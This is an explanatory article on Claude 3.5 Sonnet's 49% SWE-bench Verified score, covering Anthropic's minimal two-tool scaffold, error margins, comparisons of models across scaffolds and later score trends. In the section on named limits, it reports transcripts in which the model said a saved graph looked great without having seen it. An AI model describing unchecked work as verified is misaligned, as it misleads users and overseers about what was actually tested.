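# Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 49% on SWE-bench Verified with a minimal scaffold

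## The result and how Anthropic obtained it

On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded version of its language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported that it solved 49.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. The original version, released in June 2024, had solved 33.4%. Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), placed the new score above those of all publicly available models and of specialised coding systems. The best earlier result on the benchmark's public leaderboard was 45.2%. Anthropic used a simple set-up with a short prompt, a tool for running commands, a tool for viewing and editing files, and a loop that runs until the model ends it.

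The announcement gave the score but not the method. Erik Schluntz, the Anthropic engineer who built the set-up and ran the benchmark, described the method in a separate post, Anthropic's *Raising the bar on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2025). Anthropic's engineering blog dates the post 6 January 2025, but the text is older. The introduction to a podcast interview with Schluntz, Latent Space's *The new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Computer Use, and Building SOTA Agents*, places it a week after the announcement, and Ding (2024) summarised it on 31 October in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Elevates Performance on SWE-bench Verified*. The post's state-of-the-art claim therefore applies to October 2024. By 28 December Anthropic's entry was ninth on the leaderboard, as Ganhotra (2024) noted in *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and several of the top systems used the same model.

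### What the benchmark asks for

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original benchmark, *SWE-bench*, from public data on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Each task pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request) with the pull request (a proposed code change) that resolved it. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the fix and kept only the tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

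For each task, the system receives the text of the issue and a copy of the code from just before the fix. On average, the issue is 195 words long and the codebase has about 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files. The human fix changes an average of only 33 lines, so finding the right lines is a large part of the task.

A program grades each task by applying the system's changes and running two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so these tests check that the problem is gone. The second group passed both before and after the fix, so these tests check that nothing else broke. The system does not see the grading tests, and a task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes. The resolved rate is the share of tasks solved, with one submitted solution per task.

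The best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the full SWE-bench set. It couldn't run anything, and it had to write the whole change in one go, using files that a search program had picked as likely to be relevant and pasted into the prompt. When the prompt had room for 27,000 tokens of code (a token is a word or a piece of one), the search missed every relevant file in almost half the tasks.

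Some of the 2,294 tasks were also nearly impossible. In one, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue describes a function that ignores a setting called `copy`. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning with the exact wording the maintainers chose in a discussion the system cannot see. OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators to remove such tasks, and described the procedure in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Ninety-three developers with Python experience screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three of them separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3, or flagged another serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. For the final 500, OpenAI included as many as it could of the remaining tasks that would take a developer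 more than an hour, then picked the rest at random.

The filtering makes scores on the two sets hard to compare. OpenAI found that its model GPT-4o scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on Verified, so 49% on Verified should not be compared with older results on all 2,294 tasks. Most of the 500 tasks are also short. The developers estimated that 196 would take under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. Recent models such as Claude Opus 5 solve at least 90% of even those longer tasks, by Vals AI's count.

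### The two-tool scaffold

A language model on its own only produces text. To fix a bug, it needs software that sends it a prompt, carries out the commands it writes and returns the results. Anthropic calls this software the scaffold, and calls the model together with its scaffold an agent. *Agent Harness Design* (Anthropic, 2026) uses "harness" to mean the same thing as scaffold. SWE-bench therefore measures agents, and the same model can score quite differently in different scaffolds.

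Schluntz's stated aim was "to give as much control as possible to the language model itself". The prompt tells the model where the code is, quotes the issue and asks for the smallest change that will satisfy it. It adds that somebody has already taken care of the test files, so the model need not touch them. Then come five suggested steps:

1. Explore the repository to learn its structure.
2. Write a script that reproduces the error, and run it.
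3. Edit the source code to resolve the issue.
4. Run the script again to confirm that the error has gone.
5. Think about edge cases and make sure the fix covers them.

Anthropic ends the prompt by telling the model that its thinking can be very long. Ganhotra points out that Anthropic has not disclosed whether it also used a system message, a standing instruction that comes before the prompt.

The Bash Tool runs commands in a Unix shell, a text interface for operating a computer. Its only input is the command. Most of the tool's definition is a description in which Anthropic tells the model, among other things, that it has no internet access, that it can install software packages from a local mirror, that the shell keeps its state between calls, and that slow programs should run in the background.

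The Edit Tool has five commands. `view` prints a file with line numbers, or lists a directory two levels deep. `create` writes a new file but cannot overwrite an existing one. `str_replace` replaces one passage of a file with another, `insert` adds text after a given line, and `undo_edit` reverses the last change to a file. Every command needs an absolute path, which is the file's full address from the top of the file system.

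The scaffold sends the prompt and the tool descriptions to the model, which replies with text and usually a tool call. The scaffold runs the call, appends the output to the conversation and sends everything back. This loop continues until the model stops calling tools and submits, or until the conversation exceeds 200,000 tokens, the most the model can take in at once.

Nothing in the loop enforces the five steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024), by Schluntz and his colleague Barry Zhang, distinguishes workflows, where code written in advance fixes the path, from agents in a narrower sense, where the model chooses its own next action. Much of the earlier work on coding agents was closer to workflows. Schluntz told Latent Space that some frameworks he had looked at contained whole subsystems to detect when a model was repeating itself and make it stop. His scaffold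 had no such subsystem, did not remove failed attempts from the conversation, and did not use a searchable index of the codebase. The model found files by listing directories and opening files, which is easier on SWE-bench than in much ordinary work because many of the issues include an error trace that names the file at fault.

### A worked example

The post follows one scikit-learn task through the loop. The task concerns `RidgeClassifierCV`, a classifier that tests its own settings by cross-validation (fitting on part of the data and checking on the rest). A user had tried to turn on `store_cv_values`, an option that keeps the cross-validation results, and got a `TypeError` because the class did not accept that argument, even though other parts of the class depended on the option. The issue included the code that triggered the error.

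The model began by calling `view` on the repository. It then used `create` to save the user's code as a script, `reproduce_error.py`, and ran the script through the Bash Tool, which returned the same `TypeError`. From this it identified the cause. `RidgeClassifierCV` inherits most of its behaviour from a parent class, but its constructor (the code that sets up a new object) did not pass the `store_cv_values` option to that parent. The model used `str_replace` to rewrite the constructor in `ridge.py` so that it accepted the option, off by default, and passed it to the parent class. It reran its script, made further checks and submitted after 12 steps, and the hidden tests passed.

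Anthropic presents this as a typical case. It is an easy one, because the issue includes a script that reproduces the bug and the first fix only adds one argument in two places. Schluntz told Latent Space that many SWE-bench problems are this simple. For example, a program crashes when a value is missing, and the task only requires adding a check for it. Other runs were far longer. Some took more than 100 turns before the model submitted, and some used all 200,000 tokens.

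### Why edits work by string replacement

The format the model used to change a file mattered a good deal. Programmers usually exchange changes as diffs, which list the lines to remove and the lines to add. But each block of a diff opens with a count of the lines it covers, so the model would have to give that number before writing the code, as Schluntz and Zhang explain. Having the model write out the whole file again avoids the counting. Schluntz told Latent Space that this was the most accurate method they tried, but on a large file it uses so many tokens that it is too expensive.

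Anthropic chose string replacement as a compromise. The model copies the existing passage exactly, including spaces, and then writes the new version. The tool makes the swap only if the old passage occurs exactly once in the file. Otherwise, either the model has misremembered the code or the passage occurs more than once and the intended location is ambiguous. In both cases the model gets an error message and tries again, typically with more of the surrounding lines. Anthropic's statement in the post that this method had the highest reliability is therefore best read as a comparison among methods cheap enough to use.

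The requirement for absolute paths also came from testing. The model would change directories with a shell command and then give the Edit Tool a relative path that no longer worked. Anthropic changed the tool to require absolute paths, rather than adding a warning to the prompt, and the mistake disappeared. Interactive programs caused another failure. If the model opened the text editor Vim, the Bash Tool hung because it could not send the keystrokes Vim needed. The engineers therefore wrote in the tool's description that the model should not launch commands that never return.

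### How minimal was it?

"Minimal" fairly describes the agent's control flow, but not the work behind it. Anthropic built the agent by modifying SWE-agent, a framework from the same Princeton group that made SWE-bench. SWE-agent repeats a fixed cycle of thought, action and observation, which Anthropic loosened to allow several tool calls in a row with no thought in between. Schluntz told Latent Space that Anthropic chose SWE-agent because the shared authorship made it the most neutral starting point, and because its code was good and easy to modify.

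Schluntz said in the interview that the team did more engineering on the tools than on the prompt, and he and Zhang repeat the point in *Building effective agents*. The team gave the model a tool, read many transcripts of the model using it, and revised the tool where the model made mistakes. One of Schluntz's colleagues wrote a more detailed prompt for the hardest problems. It raised the score on those problems but lowered the overall score, apparently because the model overcomplicated the easy tasks. Schluntz called the effect very small.

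Anthropic also had an advantage over outside developers because it trained the model. The post's acknowledgements thank a group of staff for training Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do well at agentic coding. Schluntz mentioned sandboxes (sealed-off computers) in which models practise writing code during training, but would not go into detail. A scaffold can leave out loop detectors and fixed stages when the model has already learned to recover from its own errors, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably learned to do some of what earlier teams had built into software.

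### The scores and their margin of error

Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the technical document that accompanied the release, gives the percentage of tasks that each of five Claude models resolved. The task counts and margins in the table below are calculated from those percentages.

| Model | Resolved rate | Tasks solved (of 500) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0% | 245 | ±4.4 |
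| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40.6% | 203 | ±4.3 |
| Original Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% | 167 | ±4.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22.2% | 111 | ±3.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2% | 36 | ±2.3 |

The margins matter because the 500 tasks are only a sample of the bugs that could have been chosen. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urges researchers to report this uncertainty, which Anthropic did not do for SWE-bench. The simplest estimate treats each task as an independent draw. If an agent solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With *p* = 0.49 and *n* = 500, this is 2.2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 44.6% to 53.4%.

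The earlier record of 45.2% falls inside that interval. Gru.ai, a company that builds coding agents, had taken first place with the same score on 3 September 2024, according to PR Newswire (2024). Gru.ai credited improvements to its workflow, a retrieval system and support for images. Its score corresponds to 226 solved tasks, so Anthropic led by 19 tasks, or 3.8 points, which is less than the 95% margin of about 6.2 points on the difference between two such scores.

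That comparison may be too cautious, because both agents faced the same 500 tasks and some of the chance in which tasks were chosen cancels out. A sharper test looks only at tasks that one agent solved and the other did not. A net lead of 19 tasks passes the conventional 5% threshold if there were fewer than about 94 such tasks, which seems unlikely. Ganhotra counted 100 between Anthropic's agent and another that ran the same model with nearly the same prompt, and Gru.ai's quite different system would probably have disagreed more. Anthropic held the record, but the evidence that its agent was better than Gru.ai's at fixing bugs of this kind is weak. The results do support the claim that the new model, with a much simpler scaffold, had matched the best published system.

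The upgraded model solved 78 more tasks than the June model, a gain of 15.6 points with a margin of error of about 6 points. The gain is roughly five standard errors from zero, so chance does not explain it. Both versions have the same knowledge cutoff, April 2024, so more recent training text does not explain it either. Anthropic reports that the older models ran in the same scaffold, but it also describes that scaffold as optimised for the upgraded model. Some of the gain may therefore reflect tools that suited the new model better, and Anthropic published nothing that would show how much.

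### The limits that Anthropic named

Anthropic lists four difficulties in the post, the first of which is cost. Many successful runs took hundreds of turns and more than 100,000 tokens, partly because every failed attempt stays in the conversation. Schluntz accepted this to keep the scaffold simple, but thought that pruning failed attempts might become necessary for tasks that would take a person more than four hours.

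When Anthropic's team inspected failed tasks, it found some in which the model had behaved correctly but the test environment was set up incorrectly or an installation patch had been applied twice. These grading faults lower the score. Anthropic does not report how many there were.

The model often confidently submitted changes that failed the hidden tests. Schluntz told Latent Space that the largest group of remaining failures came from the model working at the wrong level, making a small patch where the maintainers had restructured the code. He blamed this partly on the model and partly on vague issues. The prompt may also have contributed, since it includes an explicit instruction to make minimal changes. In other cases the model solved the problem as the issue described it but failed tests written around the maintainers' own solution, which Anthropic called "a little less fair". OpenAI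 had screened the 500 tasks for this fault, but later audits found much more of it.

The last limit came from Anthropic's scaffold, which gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet no way to open images even though the model could interpret them. This hurt most on tasks from Matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs, where the natural way to check a fix is to look at the graph. Schluntz described transcripts in which the model's test script saved a graph to disk and the model wrote that the graph looked great without having seen it.

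## Comparisons that hold the model or the scaffold fixed

Anthropic measured the 49.0% with one model in one scaffold, so the score alone cannot show how much each contributed. To separate their contributions, researchers run either one model in several scaffolds or several models in one scaffold. People have drawn different conclusions from the results.

Schluntz thinks smarter models need less scaffolding. He told Latent Space that weaker models did need fixed steps to some extent. He compared this to managing people, where a senior engineer needs less structure than a junior one, although even expert surgeons use checklists. If he is right, the choice of scaffold should matter less as models improve.

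Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, call the scaffold a "hidden variable" and complain that public leaderboards rank agents mainly by model, as if the scaffold were constant. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports that switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified makes a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download and run.

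The two views overlap. Epoch AI finds that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, as Schluntz would expect, and Anthropic itself says the scaffold can change a score significantly. It is still unclear how large the effect is for a good model.

### The upgraded model in other scaffolds

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, collects published results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's scaffold scored 49.0%, Agentless 50.8%, AutoCodeRover 51.8%, OpenHands 53.0% and PatchPilot 53.6%. These scaffolds have little in common. Agentless takes the model through fixed stages of finding the fault, repairing it and checking the repair, with no open-ended loop. AutoCodeRover and PatchPilot are also structured workflows, while OpenHands lets the model choose its own steps and adds a web browser and an interactive Python session.

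Anthropic's scaffold scores lowest of the five, which is slight evidence that elaborate scaffolds help. But the five scores span 4.6 points, or 23 of 500 tasks, and two independent scores of this size can differ by about 6 points by chance.

Guo and colleagues give a much wider range for this model, from 33.6% to 53.6%, because they include a result for SWE-agent, the framework that Anthropic modified. That result almost certainly belongs to the older model. The survey's table labels it 20240620, a date in June 2024, whereas the upgraded model is dated 20241022. The score is also within one task of the June model's result in Anthropic's scaffold (168 tasks solved against 167, or 33.4%). If the SWE-agent result does belong to the June model, the extra 15 points of range come from the change of model.

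HAL, a Princeton project that reruns agents itself, lists a lower score for the upgraded model on its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, 38.0% from a single run. That run cost $67.09, or about 13 cents per task, while Guo and colleagues report costs of $0.78 to $4.50 per task for the same model in other scaffolds. The HAL agent probably did much less work on each bug, so its low score may reflect a small budget as much as a poor design.

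None of these figures comes from a controlled experiment. Different teams ran the agents at different times, with their own budgets, and chose which results to submit. Martinez and Franch (2025), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, examined all 99 entries then on the Verified leaderboard and 79 on a smaller one. They point out that submitters don't have to disclose how they obtained a score, and they found that no single architecture consistently produced the best results.

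### OpenHands against Anthropic, task by task

*OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, by Ganhotra, is the closest thing to a controlled comparison for the October 2024 model. The OpenHands team submitted its run a week after Anthropic's and reused Anthropic's prompt almost word for word, along with the description, input format and code of Anthropic's Edit Tool. Ganhotra found two remaining differences, a short system message and the description of the command-line tool. OpenHands's description explains how to answer or interrupt a program that is waiting for input, and Anthropic's does not.

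OpenHands solved 265 tasks and Anthropic 245. Both solved 205 of them, OpenHands alone solved 60, Anthropic alone solved 40, and 195 defeated both.

As in the comparison with Gru.ai, the test uses only the tasks that one agent solved and the other didn't, here 100 of them. If the agents were equally good, each would be equally likely to have solved any one of these tasks, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would occur about 5.7% of the time. The exact test therefore just misses the conventional 5% threshold, while a common approximation gives 4.6% and just passes it. The 4-point lead is borderline evidence that OpenHands was the better scaffold, and the true difference could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 8 points.

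Ganhotra was surprised by how many tasks only one of the two agents solved, given how similar the agents were. Much of this difference may have nothing to do with the scaffold. Xingyao Wang, an OpenHands developer, replied that rerunning the same code on the same problems typically gives different results, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. So the 60 tasks that only OpenHands solved can't simply be attributed to its scaffold, because a second run might have failed some of them and solved others that the first run missed.

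Ganhotra also found a mistake in the OpenHands prompt. One sentence gave the real location of the code, but another still pointed to `/repo`, a directory that did not exist. In several logs the model looked there, got an error and had to work out why. In at least one, it decided to create the directory and move the code into it. OpenHands still scored higher. The model's ability to recover from a wrong path unaided gives some support to Schluntz's view.

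### Three models in three scaffolds

A better test would run every model in every scaffold under the same conditions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) did this with three open-weight models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, on a newer benchmark of Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript tasks, which often require changes to several files. Each model made one attempt at each of 642 tasks in each of three scaffolds, for a total of 5,778 attempts. Each attempt had a 50-minute limit and no internet access except to reach the model.

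One of the scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent, offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The others, Pi and OpenCode, add special tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such time limit.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Best minus worst (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
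| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

The scaffold hardly mattered for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, did clearly worse in Pi than in OpenCode or mini-SWE-agent. The gap widened on a set of 51 hard tasks, where Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode. Inkling did better with mini-SWE-agent's bare command line than with Pi's fuller set of tools, so extra tools were not what helped.

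Dan and colleagues also split up the variance, a measure of how much outcomes differ between attempts. The task explained 31.7% of it, the model 2.65% and the scaffold 0.29%. Particular pairings of model and scaffold explained a further 0.36%. The remaining 65% was unexplained variation between attempts, including luck.

It would be easy to read 0.29% as proof that scaffolds are irrelevant, but the figure is compatible with a gap that any reader of a leaderboard would notice. Count a solved task as 1 and a failed one as 0. If the average success rate is *p*, the variance of the outcomes is *p*(1 − *p*). Now suppose that two scaffolds each make half the attempts and that their success rates differ by *d*. Each rate lies *d*/2 from the average, so the scaffold contributes a variance of *d*²/4. Its share of the total is

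*d*² / (4*p*(1 − *p*)).

For Inkling in Pi and OpenCode, *d* is 0.075 and *p* is about 0.88, which gives a share of 1.3%. So even a 7.5-point gap explains very little of the variation in whether an attempt succeeds. The share across all three models is smaller because the other two models' scores barely changed. By the same formula, the 4-point gap between OpenHands and Anthropic gives a share of 0.16%.

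Results of single attempts vary mostly because some tasks are harder than others and because an agent's results change from run to run. Averaging over hundreds of tasks cancels much of the run-to-run variation, and every agent faces the same tasks, so a modest difference between scaffolds becomes visible in the final scores. Variance also exaggerates the contrast between model and scaffold because it squares the differences. The model's share of the variance is nine times the scaffold's, but the typical difference between models was only about three times that between scaffolds, roughly 3.8 points against 1.3.

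These shares also depend on what Dan and colleagues chose to compare. Two of the models were already close to 100%, so a scaffold had little room to help. Including a much weaker model would have raised the model's share, and including a badly designed scaffold would have raised the scaffold's.

### Cost moves more than accuracy

The scaffold affected token use more than accuracy, at least for one model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while its accuracy was about 1.5 points lower in Pi. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in every scaffold.

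Vats and Golev found a more extreme version of the same pattern. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, but success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points. All but the largest of those differences in success rate could have been due to chance. With 50 tasks, 8 points is four tasks, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of moderate size.

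Vats and Golev also found that each scaffold had its own way of failing with both models. For example, agents in OpenCode tended to sit idle until time ran out, while those in OpenHands tended to run out of turns. They conclude that a model's name does not fully describe what a benchmark measured. Their data support this better for cost and waiting time than for accuracy.

### Where the scaffold changed the score

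The idea that scaffolds matter goes back to *SWE-agent* (2024), in which Yang, Jimenez and colleagues argued that language models are a new kind of computer user and would benefit, as people do, from interfaces built for them. Guo and colleagues credit that work with the first experiments showing that a redesigned interface could substantially raise SWE-bench scores with the same model. Models of that period had a lot of room to gain from better scaffolds. In the survey's table, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 23.2% of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and 38.8% in Agentless. The difference is 78 tasks, the same as between the June and October versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Anthropic's scaffold. The GPT-4o figures are collected results, though, not a controlled comparison.

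The scaffold can still have a large effect with newer models. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 tasks from CORE-Bench, in which an agent must rerun the code behind a scientific paper and report a result. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 51.3% in a scaffold called CORE-Agent. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, even with only 39 tasks.

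Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent but only 92.3% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, so CORE-Agent was not simply a bad scaffold. GPT-5.4's trouble there may be explained by how it got its answers. According to the logs, it read them from a picture of a graph in 56% of CORE-Agent runs, against 1% in Codex CLI, and this often failed when the model used it as a fallback after giving up on the code. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks, though some of those differences may be the run-to-run variation that Wang described. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and scaffold cannot be cleanly separated.

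*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports another large scaffold effect, on a different kind of problem. Agents had to construct an input that would send a C or C++ program down a chosen path, a skill used in finding security flaws. Kimi-K2.6 solved 16.7% of the tasks in Kimi Code, its developer's scaffold, and 3.7% in Terminus 2, a general-purpose one. Qwen3.7-Max solved 13.3% in its developer's scaffold and none in Terminus 2. The paper cautions that two models are too few to generalise from. Its main results add some support, since all five models run in both Terminus 2 and Claude Code did better in Claude Code, averaging 33% against 7%.

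Guo and colleagues looked at the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which offers a broader but less controlled comparison. Among 20 models that appeared in at least three scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst score was 13.6 points. Some of that gap must reflect differences in effort and budget between the teams, and the gap also grows with the number of entries. Still, together with the controlled cases from CORE-Bench and SWE-Test, it suggests that the small effects on SWE-Bench Pro V2 may not generalize. Scaffolds seem to matter most where the model is weak at the task or where the scaffold leads it into a poor method.

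### One minimal scaffold for every model

The SWE-bench team instead fixed the scaffold, so that differences in score would reflect the model. Its scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of Python. It gives the model a command line but no editing tool, and the model repeatedly reasons, issues a command and reads the output. The team uses one configuration for all models and, according to its notes on SWE-bench Verified, does not tune it to raise scores. For Verified, the SWE-bench leaderboard now shows these results by default.

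Even this control is imperfect. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent extracted the command from the model's text, while version 2 has the model issue it as a tool call, and the team warns that results from the two versions are not necessarily comparable.

Guo and colleagues list mini-SWE-agent scores beside the scores developers reported with their own scaffolds. The last column below, calculated from those scores, is the share of mini-SWE-agent's failures that the higher score would remove.

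| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Developer's scaffold | Gap (points) | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 | 8% |

The gap for Anthropic's models shrank from 11 points to 4, as Schluntz predicted. This is weaker evidence for his view than it first appears, because better models also leave fewer failures for a scaffold to fix. As a share of the remaining failures, the advantage of Anthropic's own scaffolds fell only from 23% to 18%.

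The comparison has other weaknesses. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page notes that Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on only 489 of the 500 tasks. Developers may also allow more computation or pick the best of several attempts. Reasoning settings also affect scores. Opus 4.5 scored 74.4% in mini-SWE-agent at medium reasoning effort and 76.8% with extended thinking, a difference more than half as large as its gap to Anthropic's scaffold. Guo and colleagues attribute the developers' advantage to decisions about the scaffold, but they define these much more broadly than the choice of prompt and tools, including extra computation and the selection of candidate solutions.

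Verdent, which sells a scaffold, found SWE-bench Verified "not particularly sensitive to agent toolkit design", a conclusion against its commercial interest. In its *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 80% in Verdent's product and 76% in Claude Code on a random subset of the tasks. With three attempts per task, the figures were 86% and 85%.

Changing the model while keeping mini-SWE-agent had a larger effect than any of these scaffold changes. The score rose by 24 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, more than twice the largest gap in the table. The model therefore seems to account for most of the progress on SWE-bench Verified since early 2025, though the scaffold makes a difference of several points at any given time.

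### Models trained on their tools

All these comparisons treat the model and the scaffold as separate parts, but developers increasingly train models to use tools. Guo and colleagues describe planning, tool use and recovery from errors as behaviours that developers now build into the model. A model may therefore do well in a scaffold partly because it was trained with similar tools, in which case some of the performance that seems to come from good scaffold design would come from that training.

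This complicates the OpenHands comparison, since both agents used the Edit Tool that Anthropic had built for its own model. It may also put models at a disadvantage in mini-SWE-agent, which has no editing tool. Epoch AI tries to reduce the problem by offering both an Anthropic-style text editor and an OpenAI-style tool for applying changes, alongside the command line. Scores rose significantly with its major upgrade in February 2026, but Epoch changed the scaffold, the test environments and the token limits together, so the effect of the tools can't be separated from that of the other changes.

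Familiarity cannot be the whole explanation, unless Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Max were also trained on tools like Claude Code's. In the SWE-Test results, both models did best in Claude Code, a rival company's product. Kimi-K2.6 solved 35.0% of the tasks there, more than twice its score in Kimi Code, and Qwen3.7-Max solved 30.0%, compared with 13.3% in its developer's scaffold.

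## Scores from October 2024 to late 2026

Anthropic held the record for a week, until an OpenHands run dated 29 October 2024 scored 53.0%. By 28 December, eight entries ranked above Anthropic's. OpenHands and several other leading systems used the same model as Anthropic, so these first gains are poor evidence of how fast models were improving. The scores of successive models in roughly the same scaffold are better evidence. They can't establish why results improved, however, because each new model differed from the last in several ways at once.

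### Two series of comparable runs

Anthropic submitted later models to the leaderboard with much the same set-up, a command-line tool and a string-replacement editor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had a planning tool, which Anthropic dropped for Claude Sonnet 4. A second series of scores comes from mini-SWE-agent, the command-line-only scaffold that the SWE-bench team announced in July 2025 with a score of 65%. The team ran the first two models in the right-hand column below, and Vals AI, an independent model-testing company, ran the other four.

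| Model | Released | Two-tool scaffold | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 49.0% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 63.2% | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 72.4% | 64.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | – | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | – | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | – | 97.0% |

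The July date for Opus 5 comes from the timeline in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), and Vals AI listed the 97.0% on 1 September. Four other Anthropic models fall between the last two rows: Sonnet 5 at 79.6%, Opus 4.7 at 82.0%, Opus 4.8 at 88.6% and Fable 5 at 95.0%. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new models, so the series ends there.

Scores in the two columns are not directly comparable. The two models that appear in both scored 10.4 and 7.5 points lower in mini-SWE-agent. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet would therefore probably have scored below 49% there, and the increase from 49.0% to 97.0% probably understates the gain within a single scaffold.

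The second column is not perfectly uniform either. The SWE-bench team set the temperature to 0 where a model allowed it in version 1 of mini-SWE-agent, but does not set it in version 2. Scores also depend slightly on who runs the test. In the team's own February 2026 run, described in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026), Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% and Opus 4.6 scored 75.6%, but in Vals AI's results Opus 4.6 scored higher. A difference of two or three points between neighbouring models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

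Developers' own figures tend to be higher. According to InfoQ's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Tops SWE-Bench Verified, Extends Coding Focus beyond 30 Hours*, Anthropic reported 77.2% for Sonnet 4.5. Vals AI's result for the same model was 7.2 points lower. Mixing the two kinds of score would create jumps and dips unrelated to the models themselves.

The cost of a given score fell too. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small Chinese model, resolved 88.8% of the tasks in Vals AI's test at about one cent per task. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved about half the tasks in more elaborate scaffolds, at published costs starting at 78 cents per task.

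### Why points per month mislead

The score roughly doubled in 21 months, from 49% to 97%. Over the same period, the share of tasks that the agent failed fell from 51% to 3%, a factor of 17. The drop in failures is closer to what a user would notice, since somebody has to find and repair each failure.

The factor of 17 is uncertain because a 3% failure rate on 500 tasks is only 15 failures. A 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 1.8% to 4.9%, so the true factor could be from about 10 to 28.

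A gain of the same number of points also removes a larger share of the failures when the score is already high. Going from 49% to 59% removes a fifth of the failures, while going from 87% to 97% removes more than three quarters. An agent that removes the same fraction of its failures each month will therefore gain fewer points each month, and its progress will appear to slow on a chart of scores.

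Scores rose more slowly in late 2025. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026), the best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, or one point a month. The two-tool series had risen by 3.3 points a month between October 2024 and May 2025.

Part of this slowdown is arithmetic. In the earlier period, each month removed about 8% of the remaining failures, and in the later one about 4.5%. Measured in points, the pace fell by 70%, but measured in failures it fell by about half. So progress on the benchmark did slow, though less than the raw scores suggest. (The later figures are developers' own, so the comparison is rough.)

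Scores then rose quickly. From Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to Opus 5 in July, the number of failed tasks in Vals AI's runs fell from 109 to 15. At the earlier, slower rate of one percentage point a month, the score would have been about 83% in July. By then OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of flawed tests and contamination, and the contamination is a reason to discount some of the late rise.

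Vals AI's breakdown by difficulty shows that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.6 much more on long tasks than on short ones. On tasks that human reviewers thought would take under 15 minutes, Opus 4.6 solved 90% and Opus 5 added 8 points. On the 42 tasks rated at one to four hours, the share solved rose from 43% to 90%. The overall score reflects little of this improvement because the set has so few long tasks.

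### The successor test

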